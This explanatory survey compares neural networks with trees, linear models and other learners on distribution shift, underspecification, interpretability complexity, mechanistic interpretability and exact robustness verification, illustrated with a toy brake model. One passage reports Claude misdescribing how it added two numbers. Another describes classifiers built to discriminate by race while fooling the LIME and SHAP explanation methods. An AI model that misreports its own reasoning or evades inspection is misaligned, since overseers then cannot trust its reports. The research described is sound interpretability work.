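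Newer versions still have this problem. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine foundation models on up to three of the TableShift tasks. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. They report losses of 0.003 to 0.060 for all nine, although their breakdown also includes a few slight gains. Models that did better on familiar data again tended to do better on shifted data. The researchers didn't test tree-based models, so their results can't show which family loses more. *Beyond IID* tested both families, and the methods that overtook foundation models on grouped tables included conventional networks as well as trees.

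There is still little evidence on whether the simplest models are safer when conditions change. TableShift left out linear models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) studies readable models that add up separate effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, and it describes the question of whether interpretable models generalise differently under shift as "largely unanswered".

### Training the same model twice

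Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the image network ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images the fifty networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

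Individual answers varied much more than average accuracy. Two of these networks typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Some of that disagreement is expected, because the networks were right only 26% of the time and there are many ways to be wrong. The same kind of problem appeared in ten versions of a network that looks for eye disease, which behaved alike on photographs from familiar cameras but differed on photographs from a camera they had not been trained on.

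D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the accuracy target do not determine which of many equally good models the training procedure will return. They repeated the ImageNet experiment with a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Pairs of training runs disagreed on only 6% of ordinary images and 25% of ObjectNet images. The larger network's predictions therefore varied less between runs, although the runs had less room to differ because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

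If an engineer trains a single decision tree twice on identical data, it usually comes out the same, but a slight change in the data can change the tree a great deal. Suppose that for the toy brake, the question "is the gap below 0.4?" sorts 90 of 100 past situations correctly, and "is the closing speed above 0.5?" sorts 89. The tree starts with the gap. If the engineer removes two of the situations that only the gap question sorted correctly, the tree starts with the speed instead, and every later question may change as well. *Bagging Predictors* (Leo Breiman, 1996) classes both trees and neural networks as unstable and nearest-neighbour methods as stable. Its remedy for instability, combining trees trained on random samples of the data, later became part of the random forest. Averaging several networks steadies them in much the same way.

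Linear models can also behave unpredictably on new data. Geneticists use them to predict traits from genetic variants, many of which are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different selection of these correlated variants. The models were about equally accurate on British patients, but their accuracy varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy on the first group was only weakly related to its accuracy on the second (a correlation of 0.135).

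### Is flexibility to blame?

Even a rigid model can be unpredictable when the data doesn't determine the values its predictions depend on. D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two fitted numbers, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that the infection lasts. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determines only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

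There is nevertheless a respectable argument for distrusting flexible models. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured a family's flexibility, or capacity, by the largest number of points, d, that it can label in every possible way. For a straight-line boundary with two inputs, d is 3. If the n training examples come independently from the same source as future inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

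true error ≤ training error + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06 for the straight line. For a family with d = 1,000 it is 0.63, which makes the bound nearly useless. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so for such a network the bound exceeds 1 and excludes no possible error rate.

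Very large networks generalise well anyway. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise training images with completely random labels. The same networks, when trained on the correct labels, classified most new images correctly. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which a model's error on new data can rise as the model grows, until it is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. They found it in tree ensembles as well as networks. These results are consistent with the bound, which gives only an upper limit, but they mean that capacity alone is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. A common explanation is that training tends to settle on fairly simple functions among the many that fit the data, though researchers still disagree about why.

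Spare capacity does make a model less predictable. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. As the network and the data grow, two versions with different random weights have practically the same average error but compute very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one version, can triple its error while barely affecting the other. Flexibility can therefore make underspecification worse, although the epidemic model has the same problem without it.

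The main difficulty is that average error is a poor guide to what a model does on any single input. Each of the fifty ResNet-50 networks was wrong on about 24.1% of the ordinary test images. Two such networks could agree on every image, or they could err on entirely different images and so disagree on 48.2%. The measured disagreement was 16%, which no bound on average error could have predicted, because such a bound limits how many images a model gets wrong and not which ones. An engineer who wants to know what a learned brake will do at a particular gap and speed has to examine the fitted model at that point. This means following one branch in a small tree, but it takes considerably more work with a thousand trees or a large network.

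## Are neural networks harder to interpret than other models?

Neural networks are usually harder to interpret than a short decision tree or a linear model with a few inputs, but an ensemble of several hundred trees can be just as hard. The comparison depends on what someone wants to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that people often call linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable without defining the word. He distinguished several possible meanings, and a model can do well by one and badly by another.

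### What "interpretable" can mean

The strictest definition of interpretability requires that a person can work through every step of the model, from input to output, in a reasonable time. A decision tree three questions deep easily meets it. A tree twelve questions deep can contain 4,095 questions. Anyone can follow one of its decisions, which takes only twelve answers, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. In a forest of 500 such trees, even a single decision is too long to follow, at 6,000 answers, and the whole forest can contain about two million questions.

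A ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden units has only 13 weights and constants, so a person with a calculator can follow it. Lipton concluded that no model family is interpretable in itself, and that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its trees for this reason.

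A weaker definition of interpretability is that each part of the model means something. In a decision tree, the question "is the gap below 0.4?" has an obvious meaning, even if the tree is enormous. The weights of a linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age is also an input. The inputs need a meaning too. A tree that splits on the 32 numbers a language model computes from a text is no easier to interpret than the language model.

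People may also call a model interpretable if someone can explain its decisions afterwards without following its calculations, which is called post-hoc explanation. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense, because they can give reasons for what they did but nobody can trace how their brains produced it.

### Four questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed a formal comparison in which one family of models is more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. They studied models whose inputs and output are all yes or no.

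Suppose a simplified brake has three such inputs: whether the gap is short, whether it is closing fast and whether the road is wet. A linear model gives 3, 2 and 1 points for a yes to each, and the car brakes if the total is at least 4, so it brakes if the gap is short and at least one of the other answers is yes. A small decision tree can express the same rule. When all three answers are yes, the car brakes, and a driver might ask several things about that decision.

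One question is how few answers would have to change to reverse the decision. Here one is enough, because without a short gap the total falls to 3. Another question is whether certain answers guarantee the decision regardless of the rest. Barceló and colleagues call such a set of answers a sufficient reason. A short gap and a high closing speed form one, because together they already make 5 points. The driver might also want the smallest sufficient reason, which here contains two answers. Finally, if only the short gap is known, the driver might ask how many of the four possible combinations of the remaining answers lead to braking. Three of them do.

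| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

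An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision requires searching for a set of answers, and checking even one candidate set is coNP-complete. #P-complete problems are the counting versions of NP problems.

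The results in the tree column also hold for free binary decision diagrams. These are like trees, except that branches may rejoin, and no path may test the same feature twice. Barceló and colleagues call the linear models perceptrons.

Some questions about linear models are easy to answer because each input contributes separately. To find the smallest change that alters the decision, a computer reverses the largest contributions first. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it keeps the largest contributions and assumes that every other input counts against the decision. In the brake example, the short gap's 3 points are not enough, but 3 + 2 are. Counting is harder because a computer may have to consider very many input combinations that fall just above or below the threshold. But counting takes polynomial time for a linear model if the weights are small whole numbers, and there are fast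 approximations for other weights. Under standard assumptions, neither approach works for ReLU networks.

A computer can work up from the leaves of a tree, recording at each question the fewest answers that must change to reach the opposite decision. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because a branch may include questions that don't matter. Suppose the first question in the braking tree is whether the road is wet. On a dry road with a short gap and a high closing speed, the branch that leads to braking contains three questions, though the last two answers would have been enough.

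ReLU networks are harder to interpret because they can compute any logical formula. A unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and one that outputs max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". Questions about networks are therefore at least as hard as the same questions about arbitrary logical formulas. Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the size of the weights is limited and a further, less familiar assumption holds.

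These results support the common belief that networks are harder to interpret, but Barceló and colleagues say their measure does not define human understanding. A computer can quickly find the smallest input change that alters a tree's output, even if the tree has a million leaves and no person could read it. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because each is easier on one of the questions.

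Decision trees can also lose their advantage if explanations should consider only realistic inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a tree that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. A sufficient reason for the tree's decision is a set of pixels that guarantees it, normally for every possible setting of the other pixels, including settings that produce pictures of cats. Engineers can train a second model to exclude such pictures, but that model may have to be a neural network. In that case, finding even a sufficient reason with no unnecessary pixels becomes NP-hard.

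### Many trees, or two linear models

Single trees are rarely the most accurate models for tabular data, so comparing networks with tree ensembles is more practical. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of trees and ensembles of linear models both fall into the same complexity classes as neural networks on all four questions. By this measure, a random forest is no easier to interpret than a network in the worst case.

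Tree ensembles are easier to interpret when they have few trees. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, so a computer can go through the possible combinations of leaves. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations, while 500 such trees have up to 20^500. For any fixed number of trees, three of the four questions can be answered in polynomial time, as can a fifth that Bassan and colleagues studied, how to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. Only finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard, as it is for a single tree. Limiting the size of the trees doesn't help if their number can grow.

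Combining even two linear models can make interpretation computationally hard. One model can accept a selection of numbers when its sum is at least some target, and the other when its sum is at most that target. Both models accept a selection only if its sum equals the target exactly. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers are large. With only five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason reaches the same complexity class as it does for neural networks.

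Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. That is good advice if a computer will produce the explanations, but someone reading the trees would probably prefer shallow ones.

Additive models offer another compromise. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A person can plot every curve in an additive model, so each part of the model has a meaning. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) showed that the type of curve affects how easily a computer can answer questions about the model. With splines, which are smooth curves built from simple polynomials, a computer can find the smallest change that alters a prediction, or the smallest sufficient reason for it, in polynomial time. If each curve is a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble and the inputs are continuous,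 both problems become hard because it is hard to find a curve's lowest point. If each input has only a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all, and the type of curve no longer matters.

These worst cases need not be typical. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) used a neural network verifier to find how far each input could lower the score, then ranked the inputs by that amount. With 1,000 inputs, finding the smallest sufficient reason then takes about ten more calls to the verifier. A common method for ordinary networks would make 1,000 calls and might still return a larger set of inputs than necessary.

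They also warn against trusting the plotted curves too much. People usually draw the curves from sampled points, so a plot can miss a dip between two samples that is large enough to reverse a decision. Someone looking at one model of credit applications might conclude that a single input determined the outcome, when a small change to either of two others could reverse it.

### Does accuracy require an opaque model?

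In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people often accept opaque models for no good reason. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. On tables with meaningful columns, she says, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once an analyst has prepared the data properly. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which led to much larger improvements.

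Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The program that found these rules, CORELS, minimises

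share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A short list of rules also leaves fewer chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter each of COMPAS's 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS isn't a neural network, which makes the comparison less relevant here. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her more relevant evidence is that standard machine learning methods also predicted rearrest no better than interpretable ones, across many types of crime.

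Additive models are some of the best evidence for her view. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues found that these models could predict deaths from pneumonia about as accurately as tree ensembles. One term in their model lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. As Lipton explains, these patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have put asthma patients in danger. In an additive model, a doctor can see this term and remove it. A network trained on the same data might well have learned the same pattern, but it would have been harder to find.

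Rudin also gives a general reason to expect good interpretable models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large and varied, she argues, it probably contains an interpretable one. This is plausible for predicting rearrest or credit risk, but a large set doesn't guarantee an interpretable model. The fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seeds had almost the same accuracy, and all were equally hard to interpret.

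The main reply to Rudin is that nearly all of this evidence comes from tables. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, though she thinks engineers can still make image networks more interpretable. For example, a network can compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples and base its decision on the matches. This helps people see the basis for the decision, but the network still determines what counts as a match. On tables, too, more accurate methods have appeared since she wrote, and linear models now lose most comparisons with the best methods. They may often lose by little, however. Rudin's weaker proposal would show whether they do, because it would require anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are.

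### How far to trust explanations added afterwards

Engineers who need an opaque model often add a post-hoc explanation. Some methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one. Others produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

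An explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified because COMPAS may depend on race only indirectly, through correlated factors such as age and criminal history. A model that used race could then predict the scores even if COMPAS didn't use race itself. The scores may still be unfair, but the linear model can't show where any unfairness comes from.

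Saliency maps have a different weakness. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one highlighting evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and the other evidence that it shows a flute. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned.

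People can also deliberately design models to mislead explanation methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, use to probe a model. The explanations often attributed the classifiers' decisions to an irrelevant input instead of race.

Post-hoc explanations can still help engineers find mistakes. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation could have exposed this. But an engineer who finds one mistake can't conclude there are no others.

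Language models can explain themselves in words, but these explanations can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

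### Looking inside the network

The researchers could notice this mismatch because they had a partial account of the actual calculation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to get such accounts by reverse-engineering a trained network. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and circuits, which are connected groups of features or units that carry out a task.

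Researchers can then test what they find by intervening in the network. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude mention the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. They also studied how Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were active by the end of that line, before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

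Neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which units 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", units 1 and 3 "chair", and units 2 and 3 "bread". With one concept per pair, 1,000 units could represent 499,500 concepts. But activity in unit 1 alone doesn't distinguish a cat from a chair. If a cat and a chair occur together, all three units are active, just as they are for a cat and some bread, so the code works only if few concepts are present at once.

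In 2023 researchers began using a second network to separate these overlapping patterns into features, and got promising results on a small model of 512 units. Over the next two years, much of the optimism faded. Different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One feature labelled "God" could respond to almost any religious or awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

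Interest has since revived. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argues that many units seem to have several meanings only because researchers described them badly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his example of a unit that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning.

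Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this can give a complete picture. A unit that usually detects pointed objects might do something different in combination with another unit. A rare exception may not matter much for a general understanding of the network, but it matters a great deal for a proof about every input.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers have used their understanding of how a network works to prove how well it performs in at least one simple case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The researchers could check all of the about 16.8 million possible sequences, but they wanted to know whether understanding the network would allow a shorter proof.

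The mechanism is fairly simple. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so a 50 gets about 53% of the attention even when the other three numbers are all 49.

Gross and colleagues used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy across all sequences. For example, they showed that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them, so a computer has far fewer cases to check. Other proofs save more work by treating many small numbers as if they all had the worst value among them.

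| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a more careful way of adding the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, but it leaves nearly 800,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. The researchers found better guarantees for networks that their simplified account matched more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, since a good explanation should give a strong guarantee with little work.

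A proof about a neural network has to assume the worst about the parts nobody understands. Ten unrelated errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 0.3, because some cancel out, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, small errors passed through several matrices in succession, and the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed almost no accuracy. These networks had a single layer and lacked the ReLU-style layers found in most language models. The problem is likely to get worse with more layers, and Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of strict proofs.

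A verifier can also check the explanation itself. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the outputs on some sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stayed close for every input in a small region.

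Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in four image networks, both by sampling and with a verifier. Depending on the task, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling matched the full network throughout the region. All of the circuits found with the verifier did, as the method requires, and they were only slightly larger on average. The verified method took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues used small networks from verification research, and they acknowledge that verifiers still can't handle the most advanced models.

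## What does it cost to verify each kind of model exactly?

Exact verification of a linear model or a single decision tree is nearly as quick as running the model. For a large tree ensemble or neural network, it can take longer than anyone could wait. An exact verifier is both sound and complete. The toy brake is small enough to show what takes the time. Every version below outputs "do not brake" when the gap (x1) is 0.6 and the closing speed (x2) is 0.3. The verifier must determine whether the output is the same everywhere in the square where each reading is within 0.1 of those values.

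### Linear models and single trees

Suppose the brake is a linear model with the score 2x1 − x2 − 0.3. At (0.6, 0.3) the score is 0.6. Lowering x1 by e takes 2e off the score, and raising x2 by e takes off another e. No other change of that size does more damage, so the lowest possible score is 0.6 − 3e. It reaches zero at e = 0.2, which is the maximal safe radius, and the brake passes. The same calculation works for any number of inputs:

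safe radius = |score| / (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

Exact verification takes only one pass over the weights. The model may still not be robust, because having many weights can make the radius tiny.

Now suppose the brake is a decision tree that brakes if x1 is at most 0.45 or x2 is above 0.55. Each question on the way to a leaf limits one input, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to verify a tree exactly. The method starts at the first question with an unlimited box, moves one side inwards at each question, and measures how far the input is from the box of every leaf with a different answer. The toy tree has two braking leaves. The nearest point with x1 at most 0.45 is 0.15 away, and x2 has to rise by more than 0.25 to reach the other leaf, so the safe radius is 0.15. The running time grows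 in proportion to the number of questions and leaves, so even a tree with a million leaves is easy to verify.

Both models are also easy to check against a rule about the task, such as "always brake when the gap is below 0.1 and the closing speed is above 0.5". In the tree, every input with a gap below 0.1 reaches the first braking leaf. In the linear model, the score under the rule's conditions stays below 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.6. These proofs cover every input to which the rule applies.

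### Why many trees are harder than one

Suppose instead that three trees add up their votes. Tree A votes +1 if x1 is above 0.55 and −1 otherwise. Tree B votes +1 if x1 is at most 0.65 and −1 otherwise. Tree C adds 0.5 throughout the square. Adding each tree's lowest vote gives a quick lower bound on the total of −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove the ensemble safe because it allows a negative total. Tree A votes −1 only if x1 is at most 0.55, and tree B only if x1 is above 0.65, so they can't both vote −1. The lowest possible total is therefore −1 + 1 + 0.5 = +0.5, and the ensemble is safe.

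An exact verifier therefore has to work out which leaves can occur together. Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. Each leaf whose box overlaps the square is a node, and a line joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. The verifier looks for cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all joined to one another. If a clique contains one leaf from each tree, some input in the square reaches all of those leaves, because boxes that all overlap in pairs must share a common region. (Three circles can overlap in pairs and still leave a hole in the middle.) In the toy ensemble, no line joins the two leaves that vote −1, so no clique contains both.

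For an ensemble of K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs, the search takes at most

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

time, where O means "up to a constant factor". The first term counts combinations of leaves. The second is far smaller when there are few inputs, and the toy brake shows why. An ensemble of 500 trees with 20 leaves each asks 9,500 questions. With two inputs, the thresholds in those questions cut the input space into a grid of at most about 23 million cells. No tree changes its vote within a cell, so a computer can simply try one point in each. With 784 pixels as inputs, neither term is any help.

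Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a tree ensemble is NP-complete in general. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause has three parts, as in "a or b or not c", and holds if at least one of them is true.

A tree ensemble can represent any such list with one small tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables and outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 100 clauses, the outputs sum to 100 only at an input that makes every clause hold. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether any input makes the sum 100 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

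Many real ensembles are easier than this. Kantchelian and colleagues found the smallest change exactly using integer programming, a general optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which leaf the input reaches in each tree. A faster method from Chen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the safe radius. It divides the trees into small groups, lists the combinations of leaves that can occur within each group, and adds up the groups' worst cases. In the toy ensemble, grouping trees A and B gives the exact answer of +0.5. Merging groups into larger ones tightens the bound until it becomes exact, but the user can stop at any time and still have a sound bound.

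Their largest example uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They verified an ensemble of 200 boosted trees trained with an earlier method to resist attacks. For 78% of the test images, they proved that the ensemble gives the right answer even if every pixel shifts by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for integer programming. The comparison slightly favors the faster method, because it gives only a lower bound on the smallest shift that causes a wrong answer, while integer programming gives the exact value. On this ensemble, the bound averaged 96% of the exact value.

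For ordinarily trained ensembles on nine datasets, the bound ranged from 66% to 100% of the exact distance. On HIGGS, a tabular physics dataset, integer programming averaged 68 minutes per input and the faster method averaged 1.3 seconds. On an ordinarily trained MNIST ensemble, an attack that searched for nearby adversarial examples found them at an average distance of 0.070. The exact distance averaged 0.011, measured on a smaller sample because it took so long to compute. Relying on the attack would have made the ensemble seem about six times as robust as it was.

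### Ensembles trained for quick verification

Engineers can also avoid this difficulty when they train the ensemble. In 2023 Stefano Calzavara and colleagues proposed large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same input in different trees must be more than 2e apart, where e is the most that each input may shift. The toy ensemble breaks this rule because its thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65 both fall inside a square 0.2 wide. If they were more than 0.2 apart, a change in the gap could affect only one of the two trees.

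In a large-spread ensemble, then, a change to one input can affect at most one tree. An attacker can therefore push every tree to its lowest vote at once, so the exact worst case is the sum of the trees' separate worst cases. Verification takes polynomial time, and Calzavara and colleagues report that it took seconds on ordinary hardware. Their ensembles were also more robust than conventional ones, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered data.

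The rule allows few trees when a table has few columns, and many more when it has hundreds. On a scale from 0 to 1, at most five trees can have thresholds more than 0.2 apart on the same input. The toy brake has two inputs, so it could have at most ten trees, and fewer if some trees use both.

### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

A support vector machine without a kernel is a linear model, with the same formula for its safe radius. With a kernel, its score is a weighted sum of similarities to certain training examples, called support vectors. Suppose the brake has two support vectors, a safe situation at (0.8, 0.2) with weight +1 and a braking situation at (0.2, 0.7) with weight −1. The kernel is Gaussian, so similarity falls with distance r as exp(−r²/0.18). At (0.6, 0.3), the score is 0.76 − 0.17 = 0.59. Within the square, the similarity to the safe example is never below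 0.49 and the similarity to the braking example is never above 0.37. The score therefore stays above 0.1, and the brake is safe.

Here both worst cases occur at the same corner, (0.5, 0.4), so adding them gives an exact bound. With hundreds of support vectors, the worst cases usually occur in different places and the bound becomes loose, as it does for tree ensembles. Urban and Miné knew of only one method for support vector machines, which Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella published in 2019. It is sound but incomplete, and it gets tighter bounds by tracking how the similarities vary together.

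A fast exact method is unlikely to exist for every kernel. With a quadratic kernel, the score can be any quadratic function of the inputs, and finding the lowest value of such a function in a box is NP-hard. Kernel methods can therefore be hard to verify, even though they are much older than today's large networks and have a far simpler formula.

Nearest-neighbour models are easier to verify if they use only one neighbour. Suppose the stored examples are a safe one at (0.7, 0.2) and a braking one at (0.3, 0.4). The boundary is the straight line halfway between them, so the model is linear, with the score 0.8x1 − 0.4x2 − 0.28. At (0.6, 0.3) the score is 0.08, and the safe radius is 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067. The model fails the test because the point (0.5, 0.4) is inside the square but closer to the braking example, which changes the answer.

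With more stored examples, the inputs closest to any one of them form a region with flat sides. A verifier can find the closest point of each braking example's region by linear programming, a fast method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. This takes one linear program per braking example, which is slow for a million examples, but the time never grows exponentially. In 2019 Lu Wang and colleagues used the same idea for straight-line distances. If the model takes a vote among five neighbours, however, the verifier may have to consider every set of five that could be the nearest. Ten thousand stored examples contain more than 800 quadrillion sets of five, although most are never the nearest five to any input.

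### Extracting a tree from a network

Because single trees are easy to verify, an engineer might train a network and then copy its behaviour into a tree. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama tried this in 2018 for control tasks, where a model chooses one action after another. Copying is difficult because a tree trained only on situations the network encountered will eventually make a small mistake and end up in a situation the network never reached, which the tree hasn't been trained to handle.

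Their method, VIPER, therefore lets the tree take control during training. It records the situations the tree encounters, looks up what the network would have done in each, adds these cases to the training data, and fits a new tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would hurt performance more. Repeating this produced trees that performed as well as the original networks on three tasks. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and that a third, which plays a fuller version of Pong, is locally robust.

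The proofs are about the trees, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the tree instead of the network. The tasks also suited trees well, because the inputs were quantities such as positions and speeds. A tree that took the game's pixels as input would have had the same trouble that other trees have with images. For a system like the toy brake, though, extraction lets engineers train a network, which is easier to train, and then verify a tree, which is easier to verify.

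### Counting the regions of a ReLU network

Some ReLU networks are small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the brake's score is

0.15 − max(0, x1 − 0.6) − max(0, 0.6 − x1).

Each of the two units can reach 0.1 somewhere in the square, so adding their worst cases gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the score, which is too low to prove the network safe. But the first unit is positive only when the gap is above 0.6, and the second only when it is below 0.6, so they are never positive together. The score therefore never falls below 0.05, and the network is safe. As with the trees, the exact answer depends on which states can occur together.

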